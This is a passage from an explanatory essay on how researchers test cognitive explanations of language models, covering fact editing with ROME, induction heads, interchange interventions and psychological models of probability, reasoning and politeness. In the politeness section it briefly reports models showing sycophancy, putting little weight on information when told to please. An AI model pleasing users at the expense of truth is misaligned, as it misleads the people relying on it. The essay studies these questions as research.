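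Meng and colleagues proposed that these parts work like a memory with keys and values. The key is a vector that represents the subject, here the Eiffel Tower, and the value is a vector that carries information about it, such as its location. Beckmann and Queloz describe an idealised version, in which a large weight from a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature stores the fact. In a real network, one matrix of weights encodes many such associations.

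The editing method, called ROME (rank-one model editing), changes such a matrix so that the key for the Eiffel Tower produces a new value, for example one that leads to "Rome". If the matrix W turns a key k into a value Wk, the simplest edit that makes a chosen key k* produce a new value v* is:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

For the chosen key, the old value cancels out and only v* remains. Every other key k receives a share of the same change, equal to (k*ᵀk) / (k*ᵀk*). As an invented example, suppose the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0). A sentence that introduces the tower differently might produce the key (0.9, 0.3), which would receive 90% of the change, while the Brandenburg Gate's key, (0.2, 0.9), would receive 20%. ROME uses a more elaborate formula that accounts for the keys the layer usually receives, but the example shows why an edit affects nearby keys more, and why it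 can also affect facts it should leave alone.

Meng and colleagues assessed their edits with two measures that correspond well to Davies's causal systematicity. Generalisation measures whether the new answer also appears when the fact is worded differently, and specificity measures whether unrelated answers stay the same. A perfect common factor would score 100% on both. Budding reports that generalisation was high and specificity relatively high, though neither was perfect. In her example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin also places the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. She concludes that the edited part works as "a kind of causal common factor", and that there is preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in some language models.

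Generalisation to some wordings is better evidence than generalisation to others. ROME takes the key at the last token of the subject, "Tower". If two prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower" and differ only afterwards, they produce the same key, so the edited layer must supply the new value for both. Such prompts still test whether later layers use that value when the rest of the sentence changes. A prompt that introduces the tower in different words is a harder test, because the network has to produce a similar key from different text.

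### Where the fact was before the edit

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues replicated the results of Meng and colleagues, but found that editing other layers worked about as well. Causal tracing might show where a network holds a fact, but it did not reliably show the best layer to edit.

The way transformers work helps explain this. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, which later layers read. An engineer who inserts "Rome" strongly enough at an early layer can therefore influence all later layers, even if the network normally supplies "Paris" much later. A successful edit shows that later layers will use the inserted information, but not that the network kept the old information in the same place.

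The inference to a common factor has the same problem. Imagine a network that recognises the Eiffel Tower in one place but has memorised a separate route from there to "Paris" for each of ten wordings. If an edit at the shared place makes the tower resemble something in Rome, all ten answers may change, even though the network has a common factor only for recognising the tower and not for its location. To test for a common factor for location, researchers would have to disable or replace the structure the network already uses for the location, then check every wording. Writing a new fact into the network is a less direct test.

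Budding accepts that causal tracing may not reliably find common factors, and suggests that a factor may extend over several layers or that several layers may do the same job. Davies's account allows this, since he did not require a common factor to be in one place. But the claim becomes empty if the factor can be any size, because the whole network is a common cause of all its outputs. The factor therefore has to be specific, meaning that it matters for sentences about the tower's location and not for unrelated sentences.

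Individual units in a language model rarely meet that standard, because the same units take part in many different tasks. A direction across many units might do better, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature suggests. When Anthropic increased that feature's activity far beyond its usual level, the model brought up the bridge in conversations on any subject. It even named the bridge as the most calorific food at McDonald's. This shows that the feature affects the output, but not that the model depends on it to answer an ordinary question about where the bridge is.

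### Facts that follow from an edited fact

If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would also be in Italy, and a visitor to Paris could not climb it. Researchers call the further changes that an edit causes, or ought to cause, its ripple effects. The key-value account gives a reason to expect that an edit will miss some of them. An edit to the key for the Eiffel Tower changes what the layer supplies when a prompt mentions the tower. A request for a list of landmarks in Rome does not contain that key, so the edit may not affect the answer.

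Recent results fit this expectation but do not yet test it well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the RippleEdits benchmark to test whether a model edited to change one fact also gives correct answers about the logical consequences. Accuracy was 33% for LLaDA and 50% for Dream, but these figures come from only nine successfully edited facts for LLaDA and eight for Dream. Both are also diffusion models, which fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of predicting the next one, so the results may not carry over to models like GPT-J.

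Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, study edits to a network that change more than intended. They describe these ripple effects as often unpredictable and try to forecast them from how strongly the representations of different facts overlap at one intermediate layer. They mapped this overlap for 11,427 facts. On average, their measure's correlation with the actual ripple effects was 62.2% higher than that of earlier methods. If overlap spreads an edit, the edit will affect facts that the network represents similarly, whether or not they are logically related.

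If a network failed to draw consequences from a fact, that would not refute Budding's claim about paraphrases, since tacit knowledge is relative to a pattern. A network can have a common factor for all the ways of stating where the tower is and still lack one that connects cities with countries. But the failure would limit what an engineer could do with the explanation. An engineer who corrected a borrower's employer in a bank's language model, for example, could expect the correction to appear when staff reworded their question about the employer, but could not assume that the model would also revise its statements about the borrower's industry or place of work.

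### Representations in Budding's dissertation

Budding developed the account further in her dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, completed at Eindhoven University of Technology in November 2025 with Zednik as one of her supervisors. She defends a cognitivist approach, which explains behaviour by internal states and processes such as representations. She therefore needs to say when a pattern of activity counts as a representation, and she does so using the philosopher Rosa Cao's representational pragmatism.

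Cao's account requires that investigators can identify the pattern and find it again, and that they can manipulate it with the effects its supposed role implies. Neuroscientists can meet the first condition by modifying an animal so that active neurons produce a fluorescent protein, which makes a group of neurons visible. In the toy network, investigators would need a probe that picks out the same pattern whenever a sentence concerns the Eiffel Tower. To meet the second condition, they would change the pattern and check that the network now places the tower elsewhere.

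Under the second condition, investigators can't call just any convenient collection of activations a representation. The ripples in Millière and Buckner's pond would not meet this condition, because nothing in the pond uses them as a word, so changing them would not have the right effects. On Cao's account, what counts as a representation also depends on the probe and on what investigators want to explain, so two teams with different probes could find different representations in the same network and both be right.

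The dissertation combines this account with Davies's conditions and with criteria for interventions based on Woodward's interventionism. Budding then assesses two methods of explaining language models by intervening on them. She finds "convincing, albeit preliminary" evidence that at least one method identifies tacit knowledge. The evidence from fact editing supports the modest claim that some models process different wordings of a fact through shared structures. It is weaker on where those structures are and doesn't establish how newer models work, although Budding thinks it reasonable to expect tacit knowledge in them too.

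In *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an interview about the dissertation in the university's news site, Cursor, Budding suggests a more demanding test. An engineer would change a model so that it places Paris in Italy, then check whether it also places the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower there. A model that did so would have to connect the landmarks' location with the city's, at least when it answers such questions. That points to a two-step procedure, from the Louvre to Paris to a country, like the one from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Finding one common factor for "Paris" would be a start, but to confirm the procedure, researchers would also have to show that the network uses the procedure's parts in that order.

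## Testing a cognitive model by changing the network's internal states

To confirm that a network follows a procedure, researchers can find the parts that produce a behaviour and then work out what those parts do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategy "where-then-what". In the "what-then-where" strategy, researchers start with a candidate procedure and search the network for parts that match its steps. Asking a language model how it does a task can't replace either strategy, because its answer can be wrong.

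### How induction heads work

The best-known result of where-then-what research on transformers is the induction head, which makes B more probable after a sequence A B … A. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two attention heads in different layers work together to do this.

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again, and that each word is one token. At every position, the head in the earlier layer copies information about the previous token into the vector, so the vector at "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came just before it. At the second "Mrs", the head in the later layer searches for a position that came just after a "Mrs", finds "Dursley", and makes that token more probable as the next word. A single head that searched for "Mrs" would find only the first "Mrs", not the word that followed it.

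An n-gram model can learn that "Dursley" often follows "Mrs" only if its training text contains that pair, whereas the induction procedure works for any A and B. To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues used repeated sequences of random tokens. The training text could not help a network predict these tokens, so a head that finds the right earlier position and raises the probability of the right token must be using the current sequence.

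Anthropic's researchers first found induction heads in transformers with two layers and no feed-forward parts, which were small enough to analyse from their weights. Transformers with one layer do not have induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the weights behind an induction head have a fairly simple structure. In a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, changes along only three dimensions accounted for the head's appearance, and the training time needed for the head to appear grew with the square of the context length.

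### Removing induction heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning broadly, as how much a network's predictions improve as it reads more of a text. They compared the average loss at the 500th token with the average loss at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, then rose quickly to about 0.4, roughly between the 2.5 billionth and the 5 billionth training token. A difference of 0.4 means the network typically gives the actual next token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period.

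To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear alongside it, the researchers changed the design of some transformers so that a head could search directly for what came before a token. One-layer transformers with this change acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper ones acquired it earlier than usual. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from small trained networks. In those without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

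The account also predicts a particular kind of mistake. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". After induction heads formed, the networks became worse at predicting "Potter" there, because they predicted "Dursley" again. They became better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a word the passage repeats.

The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, although Budding and Zednik describe the removal experiments as confirming the explanation in the original language model. For these models, Olsson and colleagues relied mainly on induction heads and in-context learning appearing together, and they had only 15 training snapshots to compare. They acknowledge that a more general change, such as learning to pass results from one layer to another, could have produced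 both.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effects of removing induction heads from somewhat larger networks. The task was to predict artificial token sequences whose structure the network could learn only from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference. Induction heads were therefore necessary for this task in the two smaller models, while the largest could do part of it without them.

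Neither study shows how much of a chatbot's ability to learn from examples comes from induction heads. A chatbot shown three English sentences with French translations can't translate a fourth just by copying whatever followed an identical token. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads also match tokens that are merely similar, and they observed some heads that did both literal copying and more abstract matching. That makes a larger role for induction heads plausible, but removing them from a large model would test this more directly.

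Removing a part of a network also shows only that the network needs it, not what the part computes. The researchers in the 2025 study removed a head by setting its output to zero, and later layers might fail simply because they rarely receive zeros from that head. Replacing an internal value with one from another ordinary input gives more specific information.

### Swapping an intermediate value

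A simple causal model has a few variables and a rule for calculating each one. It is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the model always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. One possible procedure first calculates S = X + Y and then adds Z. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher can take the following steps:

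1. She runs the causal model on (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the answer is 6.
2. She runs it on (4, 5, 6). S is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. She returns to (1, 2, 3) but sets S to 9. The causal model now gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at the place where she thinks it holds S.
5. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrites the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and lets the later layers finish. The network passes if it answers 12.

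This is an interchange intervention, like the engineer's swap of a value between two loan applicants in the bank example. If the network still answered 6, the activations at that place would have made no difference. An answer of 15 would suggest that the place already held the total.

However, an answer of 12 does not prove that the place held X + Y. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing the sum of any two adds six to the total. A network that first calculated Y + Z would also answer 12, because 1 + 11 = 12. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses a better pair of inputs, (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6). The answer after the swap is then 14 if the place holds X + Y, 12 if it holds Y + Z and 13 if it holds X + Z. Researchers therefore need many varied pairs. To confirm the whole procedure, they must also find and test the place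 where the network holds Z.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network and the causal model agree / all swaps tested

If the network and the causal model agree after 920 of 1,000 swaps, the score is 92%. The causal model is an exact abstraction of the network if the score is 100% on all possible swaps, and an approximate one if the score is lower. Most tasks have too many pairs of inputs to try them all, so researchers test a sample.

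IIA can be low even when a network makes no mistakes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that answers every ordinary question correctly but fails some of the swaps.

### Variables spread over many units

The hardest step is often deciding which activations to swap, because a network may spread one variable over many units that also carry other information.

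Suppose the adding network has two units, and it represents S as the sum of their activations and uses the difference between them for something else. The activations are 2 and 1 for the input (1, 2, 3), and 6 and 3 for (4, 5, 6), so their sums are 3 and 9, the correct values of S. Copying only one unit's activation from the second case into the first would change both the sum and the difference. To change S from 3 to 9 and keep the difference at 1, the researcher sets the units to 5 and 4.

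*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* describes distributed alignment search, a method that learns such a combination, since nobody could guess it among thousands of units. The method rotates the vector of activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers after the swaps match the causal model's as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

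### How Alpaca checks a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method to also learn how many coordinates each variable occupies. They applied it to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. With those limits, the right answer was "Yes" for $3.50 and "No" for $9.50.

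The researchers considered four procedures:

- Check whether the price is above the lower limit, then use the result to decide.
- Check both limits separately and say yes if the price passes both checks.
- Find the midpoint of the range and compare the price's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- Combine the two limits into a single value, then decide whether the price falls inside.

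All four always give the right answer, so Alpaca's ordinary answers couldn't show which one it used, but swapping internal states between prompts could. Suppose one prompt gives a range of $2 to $6 and a price of $7, which passes the lower limit check but fails the upper one. Another gives a range of $1 to $5 and a price of $3, which passes both. If Alpaca checks the limits separately, replacing only the first prompt's upper check result with the second's should change the answer from "No" to "Yes", even though the price in the first prompt is still $7.

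Alpaca answered 85% of the ordinary questions correctly. The best IIA was at least that high for each of the first two procedures and about 72% for the other two. Random rotations gave about 50% for the first two and 60% for the others, so the gap between the two pairs is larger relative to this baseline than in the raw scores. The first two procedures don't conflict, since a network that checks both limits also checks the lower one. Wu and colleagues found that the match persisted when they changed the inputs and instructions.

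Other studies have used the test on harder tasks. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) discusses BERT, an early transformer, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. BERT was right about 90% of the time, but swaps showed that it only partly represented how matching phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", were related. The study then tried to train the missing step into the network. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses swaps to test an account of how language models keep track of what characters believe.

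### Mappings that do the network's work

The rotation that Wu and colleagues trained for Alpaca contains 16.8 million numbers. With so many numbers to adjust, training might create a match between the cognitive model and the network instead of finding one that was already there.

In an extreme case, a network that has merely memorised sums could pass every test because a program attached to it does the adding. The program would work out the original numbers from the activations, calculate the answer that S = X + Y predicts after a swap, and then write in activations that make the network give that answer.

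Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a suitable mapping exists for any algorithm and any network that meet certain conditions. Most importantly, different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that no information about the input is lost, and each possible output must be reachable from some activations at every layer. The network must also have enough units to match the algorithm's variables, and it must already solve the task. Sutter and colleagues think real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

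They also trained such mappings on a task with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm had a single intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. The researchers tried to match it to language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With flexible, nonlinear mappings, they reached an IIA of 100% even on untrained networks with random weights. This suggests that a perfect score can reflect the mapping more than the network.

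One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotations used for Alpaca. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear mapping's score rose roughly in step with the network's accuracy and approached 100% only after full training. But this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and researchers have found exceptions. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so even a linear mapping may learn part of the task.

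Another reply is that the proof does not guarantee that a mapping will work on inputs that were not used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, its score was low. A mapping that had located the network's representation of word order should have worked for any names.

These results suggest that researchers should check a high score by testing the mapping on new names, numbers or wordings, and by repeating the search on an untrained network to see how high a score it can reach there. Alpaca's results look fairly good on the first check, since the match held when the prompt changed. Wu and colleagues used random rotations for comparison, which is a weaker check than a search on an untrained network because nobody had adjusted the rotations to raise the score.

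### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues asked whether more than one explanation can pass the standard tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One procedure for computing XOR could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another could check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

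This network is small enough for researchers to examine every circuit, meaning every set of units and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could interpret each circuit's units as logic gates in about 536 ways. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two, and found that both could be mapped onto the network with an IIA of 100%, in 159 ways altogether.

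The number of explanations increased with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuits with their interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, although the effect levelled off after four functions. Language models perform many tasks with the same weights, so they may have fewer rival explanations. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

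Some of these explanations may be compatible. If either of two circuits could do a task alone, the network may use both at once. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models do have such parallel mechanisms. An explanation that mentions only one circuit would then be incomplete, and an engineer who disabled that circuit might find that the behaviour continued. Other explanations conflict, such as two that assign different logic gates to the same unit.

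Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. Budding and Zednik could accept this, since they want a cognitive model to provide prediction and control. But two explanations that agree on every swap tested so far may disagree about an untried intervention. An engineer planning that intervention needs to know which explanation is right, and the best way to find out would be to try it. If the explanations agree about every possible intervention, choosing between them makes no difference to control.

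Someone who wants to know what the network actually does may require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out, as Méloux and colleagues suggest. They found that preferring the simplest circuit was not enough to settle which explanation was correct. The choice of test also matters. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) compared three ways to test a hypothesis about a network's workings and found that each accepted some hypotheses that another rejected.

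### Activations that ordinary inputs do not produce

In the invented example, the swap set the two units to 5 and 4, a combination that perhaps no ordinary input produces. The later layers might still turn it into the expected answer, but through a route that the network doesn't use when it adds numbers normally. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this objection to distributed alignment search and called such routes dormant pathways.

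Replacing an internal value with one from another real input is less likely to activate a dormant pathway, one the network does not normally use, than setting the value to zero or increasing it far beyond its usual level. It can still do so, because the researcher combines that value with activations from a different input. A search that tries millions of rotations to get the right output could also find a dormant pathway, because activating that pathway produces the output.

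In a 2024 reply, summarised by Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that an explanation found in this way still helps people predict and manipulate the network. This is a good answer for an engineer who only wants to change what the network does, but not for someone who wants to know why Alpaca rejected a price, because a dormant pathway played no part in the rejection. Researchers can test whether a pathway matters in normal use by blocking it and checking whether Alpaca's answers to unaltered prompts get worse. If the answers stay the same, the pathway was either dormant or had a backup.

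### Finding a procedure to test

Swaps can test a procedure only after someone has thought of it. Even for XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 56 formulas that they considered simple enough for a small network, and they know of no systematic way to choose which algorithms to try. Wu and colleagues considered four procedures just for comparing a price with two limits, which supports Budding and Zednik's worry that too many procedures could perform next-word prediction.

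A negative result is also hard to interpret. If a search finds no part of a network that matches a causal model, the model may be wrong, or the search may have missed the matching part. Stanford AI Lab describes the number of possible matches in a large network as astronomical. Better search methods reduce this problem but don't suggest new procedures.

Where-then-what research, which finds a circuit before working out what it computes, can help supply these hypotheses. Anthropic's researchers discovered the induction procedure by analysing the components of small transformers, and others could then look for it in larger ones. Researchers could combine the two strategies by using a circuit to form a hypothesis about what a network computes, then testing it by swapping internal states on inputs that played no part in the discovery. They can also choose a narrower behaviour, such as how the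 network compares a price with a limit, which has few plausible explanations. A question as broad as how the network understands shopping has no clear set of answers to test.

### How much behaviour the tests cover

The variety of a network's behaviour is probably a bigger obstacle than its size. Each vector in Alpaca has 4,096 numbers, so a rotation contains 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million. The vectors in the largest K2-Horizon model have 6,144 numbers, so a rotation would contain about 38 million, a little over twice as many. A larger network also takes more computation to run, but the method stays the same. Each new behaviour, however, needs its own causal model, test inputs and search.

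The successful examples are correspondingly narrow. The test on Alpaca used one kind of question about prices, and the 2026 study of state and country capitals used 100 questions of one form. Keller and Eisenmann, who reviewed the field in July 2026, conclude that methods for explaining language models are still far from covering everything the models do. The gap is hard to express as a percentage because there is no agreed list of a language model's behaviours.

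Causal models can also leave parts of a tested behaviour unexplained. Wu and colleagues used only price ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because Alpaca made errors outside them, and they wanted a reliable behaviour to explain. Alpaca still got 15% of the remaining questions wrong, and a causal model that always checks both limits correctly cannot predict which ones. The induction procedure does predict some errors, since a network that follows it will sometimes expect "Dursley" where the text says "Potter". To predict Alpaca's errors, researchers would need a causal model with a step that can fail, such as a check on the upper limit that is unreliable when the price is within a few cents of it. They could then look for prompts in which that check had gone wrong, swap in the correct result from another prompt, and see whether Alpaca's answer became right.

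## How well models of human thought fit language models

Psychology has detailed models of how people judge probabilities, evaluate arguments and choose polite words, and researchers can test whether a language model follows the same procedures. A psychological model may predict a language model's answers and still be wrong about the process that produces them. Some cognitive scientists do the reverse and use language models as models of people, which raises the same difficulty.

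### Probability judgments

Suppose someone thinks that a day in England has a 30% chance of being rainy and a 20% chance of being cold but not rainy. The chance that it is rainy or cold must then be 50%. With A for "rainy" and B for "cold", probability theory requires:

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

When psychologists ask people for the three probabilities separately, the result is usually above zero. For other formulas of this kind, which should also equal zero, people's average error is close to zero when there are as many plus terms as minus terms. The average error is about twice as large with two extra plus terms as with one.

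Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and three other language models on 24 pairs of events and found the same pattern. The larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the answers varied most when they averaged near 50%, as people's do.

They explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. On this account, a person imagines N cases, counts those in which the event happens, and combines the count with a prior expectation that pulls the answer towards 50%:

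average answer = N/(N + 2β) · θ + β/(N + 2β)

Here θ is the person's underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior. If N is 10 and β is 1, someone whose underlying probabilities are 30%, 20% and 50% will answer 33%, 25% and 50% on average. The first two answers add up to 58%, 8 points more than the 50% they should equal. The formula adds the same constant, 1/12, to every answer, so each extra term with a plus sign increases the error by the same amount.

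A rival model has no prior and assumes instead that people misread each imagined case with probability d, which gives an average answer of (1 − 2d)θ + d. If d is 1/12, this model predicts the same averages as the Bayesian Sampler. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the language models' answers favour neither account, but they prefer the Bayesian Sampler because other research has linked next-word prediction to Bayesian inference. But a network could have learned to give moderate probabilities from the way people write about them, without sampling anything. A researcher could test the Bayesian Sampler by looking inside the network for a coherent estimate that a later step moves towards 50%, then changing that estimate and measuring how much the answer changes.

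More recent results make a shared human bias look less likely. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on a different rule. Under this rule, for example, the probability that a claim is true should equal the average of its probabilities given a careful source and a careless one, weighted by how likely each kind of source is. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 deviated from the rule by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were less coherent, but they tended to err in opposite directions, with Haiku's direct answers higher than the weighted average and Gemini's lower. Most of the incoherence varied from question to question.

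Potash used a different rule and let the models reason before answering, so the results don't show that the bias reported in 2024 has disappeared. But they count against Zhu and Griffiths' suggestion that human-like incoherence is inherent in models trained on next-word prediction.

### Arguments with believable conclusions

In traditional logic, the argument "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises. Many people reject such arguments because the conclusion is false. Psychologists call this bias towards believable conclusions a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports the effect in both people and language models on three kinds of task.

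The most influential explanation of the human bias is dual-process theory, which holds that a fast, intuitive process reacts to the conclusion and a slower, analytical one may correct it. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause in language models by giving ten of them short arguments from a set of 1,280. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it correctly judged every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. It correctly judged 98% of invalid arguments with a false conclusion but only 68% of those with a true one. These two gaps average about 35 percentage points. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the average fell to about 10 points.

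Dual-process theory would predict this improvement if writing out the reasoning serves as slow analysis. But the researchers found a simpler possible cause inside the networks. They averaged the activations for arguments that a model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents validity. They calculated a direction for plausibility in the same way, from statements that the model called true or false.

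In the two models described most fully, the directions for validity and plausibility were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for two other tasks with two possible answers, so the shared answer format does not fully explain the similarity. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could also change whether it classified an argument as valid. Models in which the two directions were more similar had larger content effects, and a correction that separated the directions reduced this bias and improved accuracy.

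A network that represents "valid" and "true" in similar ways could confuse them without having a fast and a slow process. However, the interventions worked only in later layers, so they show how the final judgment can go wrong but not where in the network the confusion begins. Networks may also have some separate mechanisms for logic. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content but are entangled with knowledge about the world. People's brains may also represent truth and validity in similar ways, but these experiments did not examine that.

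### Politeness as a trade-off between goals

A friend has baked a terrible cake and asks what you think of it. A cognitive model of polite speech, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2020, assumes that you weigh several goals when you choose your words:

P(words | opinion) ∝ exp(α · (w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · appearance))

"Information" measures how well your words convey your real opinion, and "kindness" measures how positive an opinion the listener infers from them. "Appearance" measures how well your words convey the balance between honesty and kindness that you want to project. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ represent how much you care about each goal, and α determines how reliably you choose the best option.

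In an invented example that ignores appearance, suppose "terrible" scores −0.2 for information and 1.2 for kindness, while "not amazing" scores −1.0 and 2.2. If α is 4 and the weights are 0.7 for information and 0.3 for kindness, the speaker says "terrible" 74% of the time. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the speaker says "not amazing" 75% of the time. Researchers can also estimate the weights from a speaker's choices.

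Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, did this for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They described situations like the one with the cake, gave the speaker's real opinion as one to five stars, and asked each model to choose among eight phrases. In most comparisons, models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information. Telling the models to be informative or kind changed the weights in the expected directions, but much more than it does in people. When told to make someone feel good, the models put a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on information or actual kindness. Murthy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of the truth.

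They also fitted the cognitive model to two open language models at successive stages of preference training, using two sets of feedback data and two training methods. The fitted weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to have a larger effect than the feedback data or the training method. A developer could use such measurements to notice early that training is making a model too eager to please.

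The weights are harder to defend as a description of what happens inside the network. Fitted weights predicted new answers with about half the error of randomly chosen weights, but this is a weak comparison because the random weights ignore the data. A network that had only learned which phrases people use for one-star cakes would also yield three weights. To show that the network weighs kindness, researchers would have to find an internal quantity that tracks what the listener will infer, change it, and check whether the choice of words shifts as the formula predicts. Murthy and colleagues note that the goals in the formula may not be the ones that best describe language models.

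### A map of functions inside the network

Researchers can also borrow methods from neuroscience without borrowing a theory of how people think. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide language models into functional regions, much as neuroscientists divide the brain. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then grouped features that responded to similar texts into "parcels" (270 in the small model Gemma2-2B) and gave each parcel a description, such as "Binary Fact-Check".

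These descriptions helped predict which new texts would activate a parcel. When Sun and colleagues suppressed parcels they had linked to an ability, the probability of correct answers fell more than when they suppressed unrelated parcels. Adjusting parcels associated with refusal raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma2-2B refused in one test from 38.3% to 98.6%.

The map is therefore useful for intervention, but it is not yet a cognitive model in Budding and Zednik's sense, because a list of functions does not specify the steps that lead from an input to an output. The labels can also make language models seem more like people than they are. Sun and colleagues give the example of information from earlier in a task, which a person has to memorise but a language model may only need to look up in its prompt. These are different processes, even though "memory" would be a natural label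 for both.

### When a shared error is evidence of a shared process

An error that a language model shares with people is stronger evidence of a human-like process when other processes would be less likely to produce it. Suppose a human-like process would produce a certain error 90% of the time, and a network that imitated human writing in some other way would produce it 80% of the time. Observing the error multiplies the odds in favour of the human-like process by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which is hardly any evidence. On a problem where the imitating network would produce the error only 10% of the time, observing it would multiply the odds by nine.

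Psychologists' tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe, show why the choice of problem matters. In one test, a person finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. Someone who understands beliefs will say that the person expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 could solve such problems, but they are common in the psychological literature. Keller and Eisenmann report that Ullman altered them in 2023, for example by making the bag transparent. The person can now see the popcorn, but in many of Ullman's examples GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person had a false belief. A model of how people track beliefs therefore fits GPT-3.5's answers to the original problems but not many of its answers to the altered ones.

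Memorised wording can't explain all the successes, though. In a 2024 study by Kosinski, an assistant wrote 40 new false-belief tasks by hand, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2025, Pi and colleagues examined the errors on Ullman's altered tasks and found that many had little to do with beliefs. The models had failed to infer that people can see into a transparent bag, and stating this explicitly removed many of the errors. These models are several generations old, so the results are more useful for designing tests than for judging what current models can do.

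Some researchers object to using human performance as the standard. Theory of mind varies across cultures and between people with different neurological conditions, and Meulen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that we should expect language models to show it in yet another way. On this view, it is anthropocentric bias to deny that a system has an ability merely because it doesn't work the way people do. Ku and colleagues make a related point using psychologists' distinction between competence and performance. A system may have an ability and still fail a test because of the question's wording.

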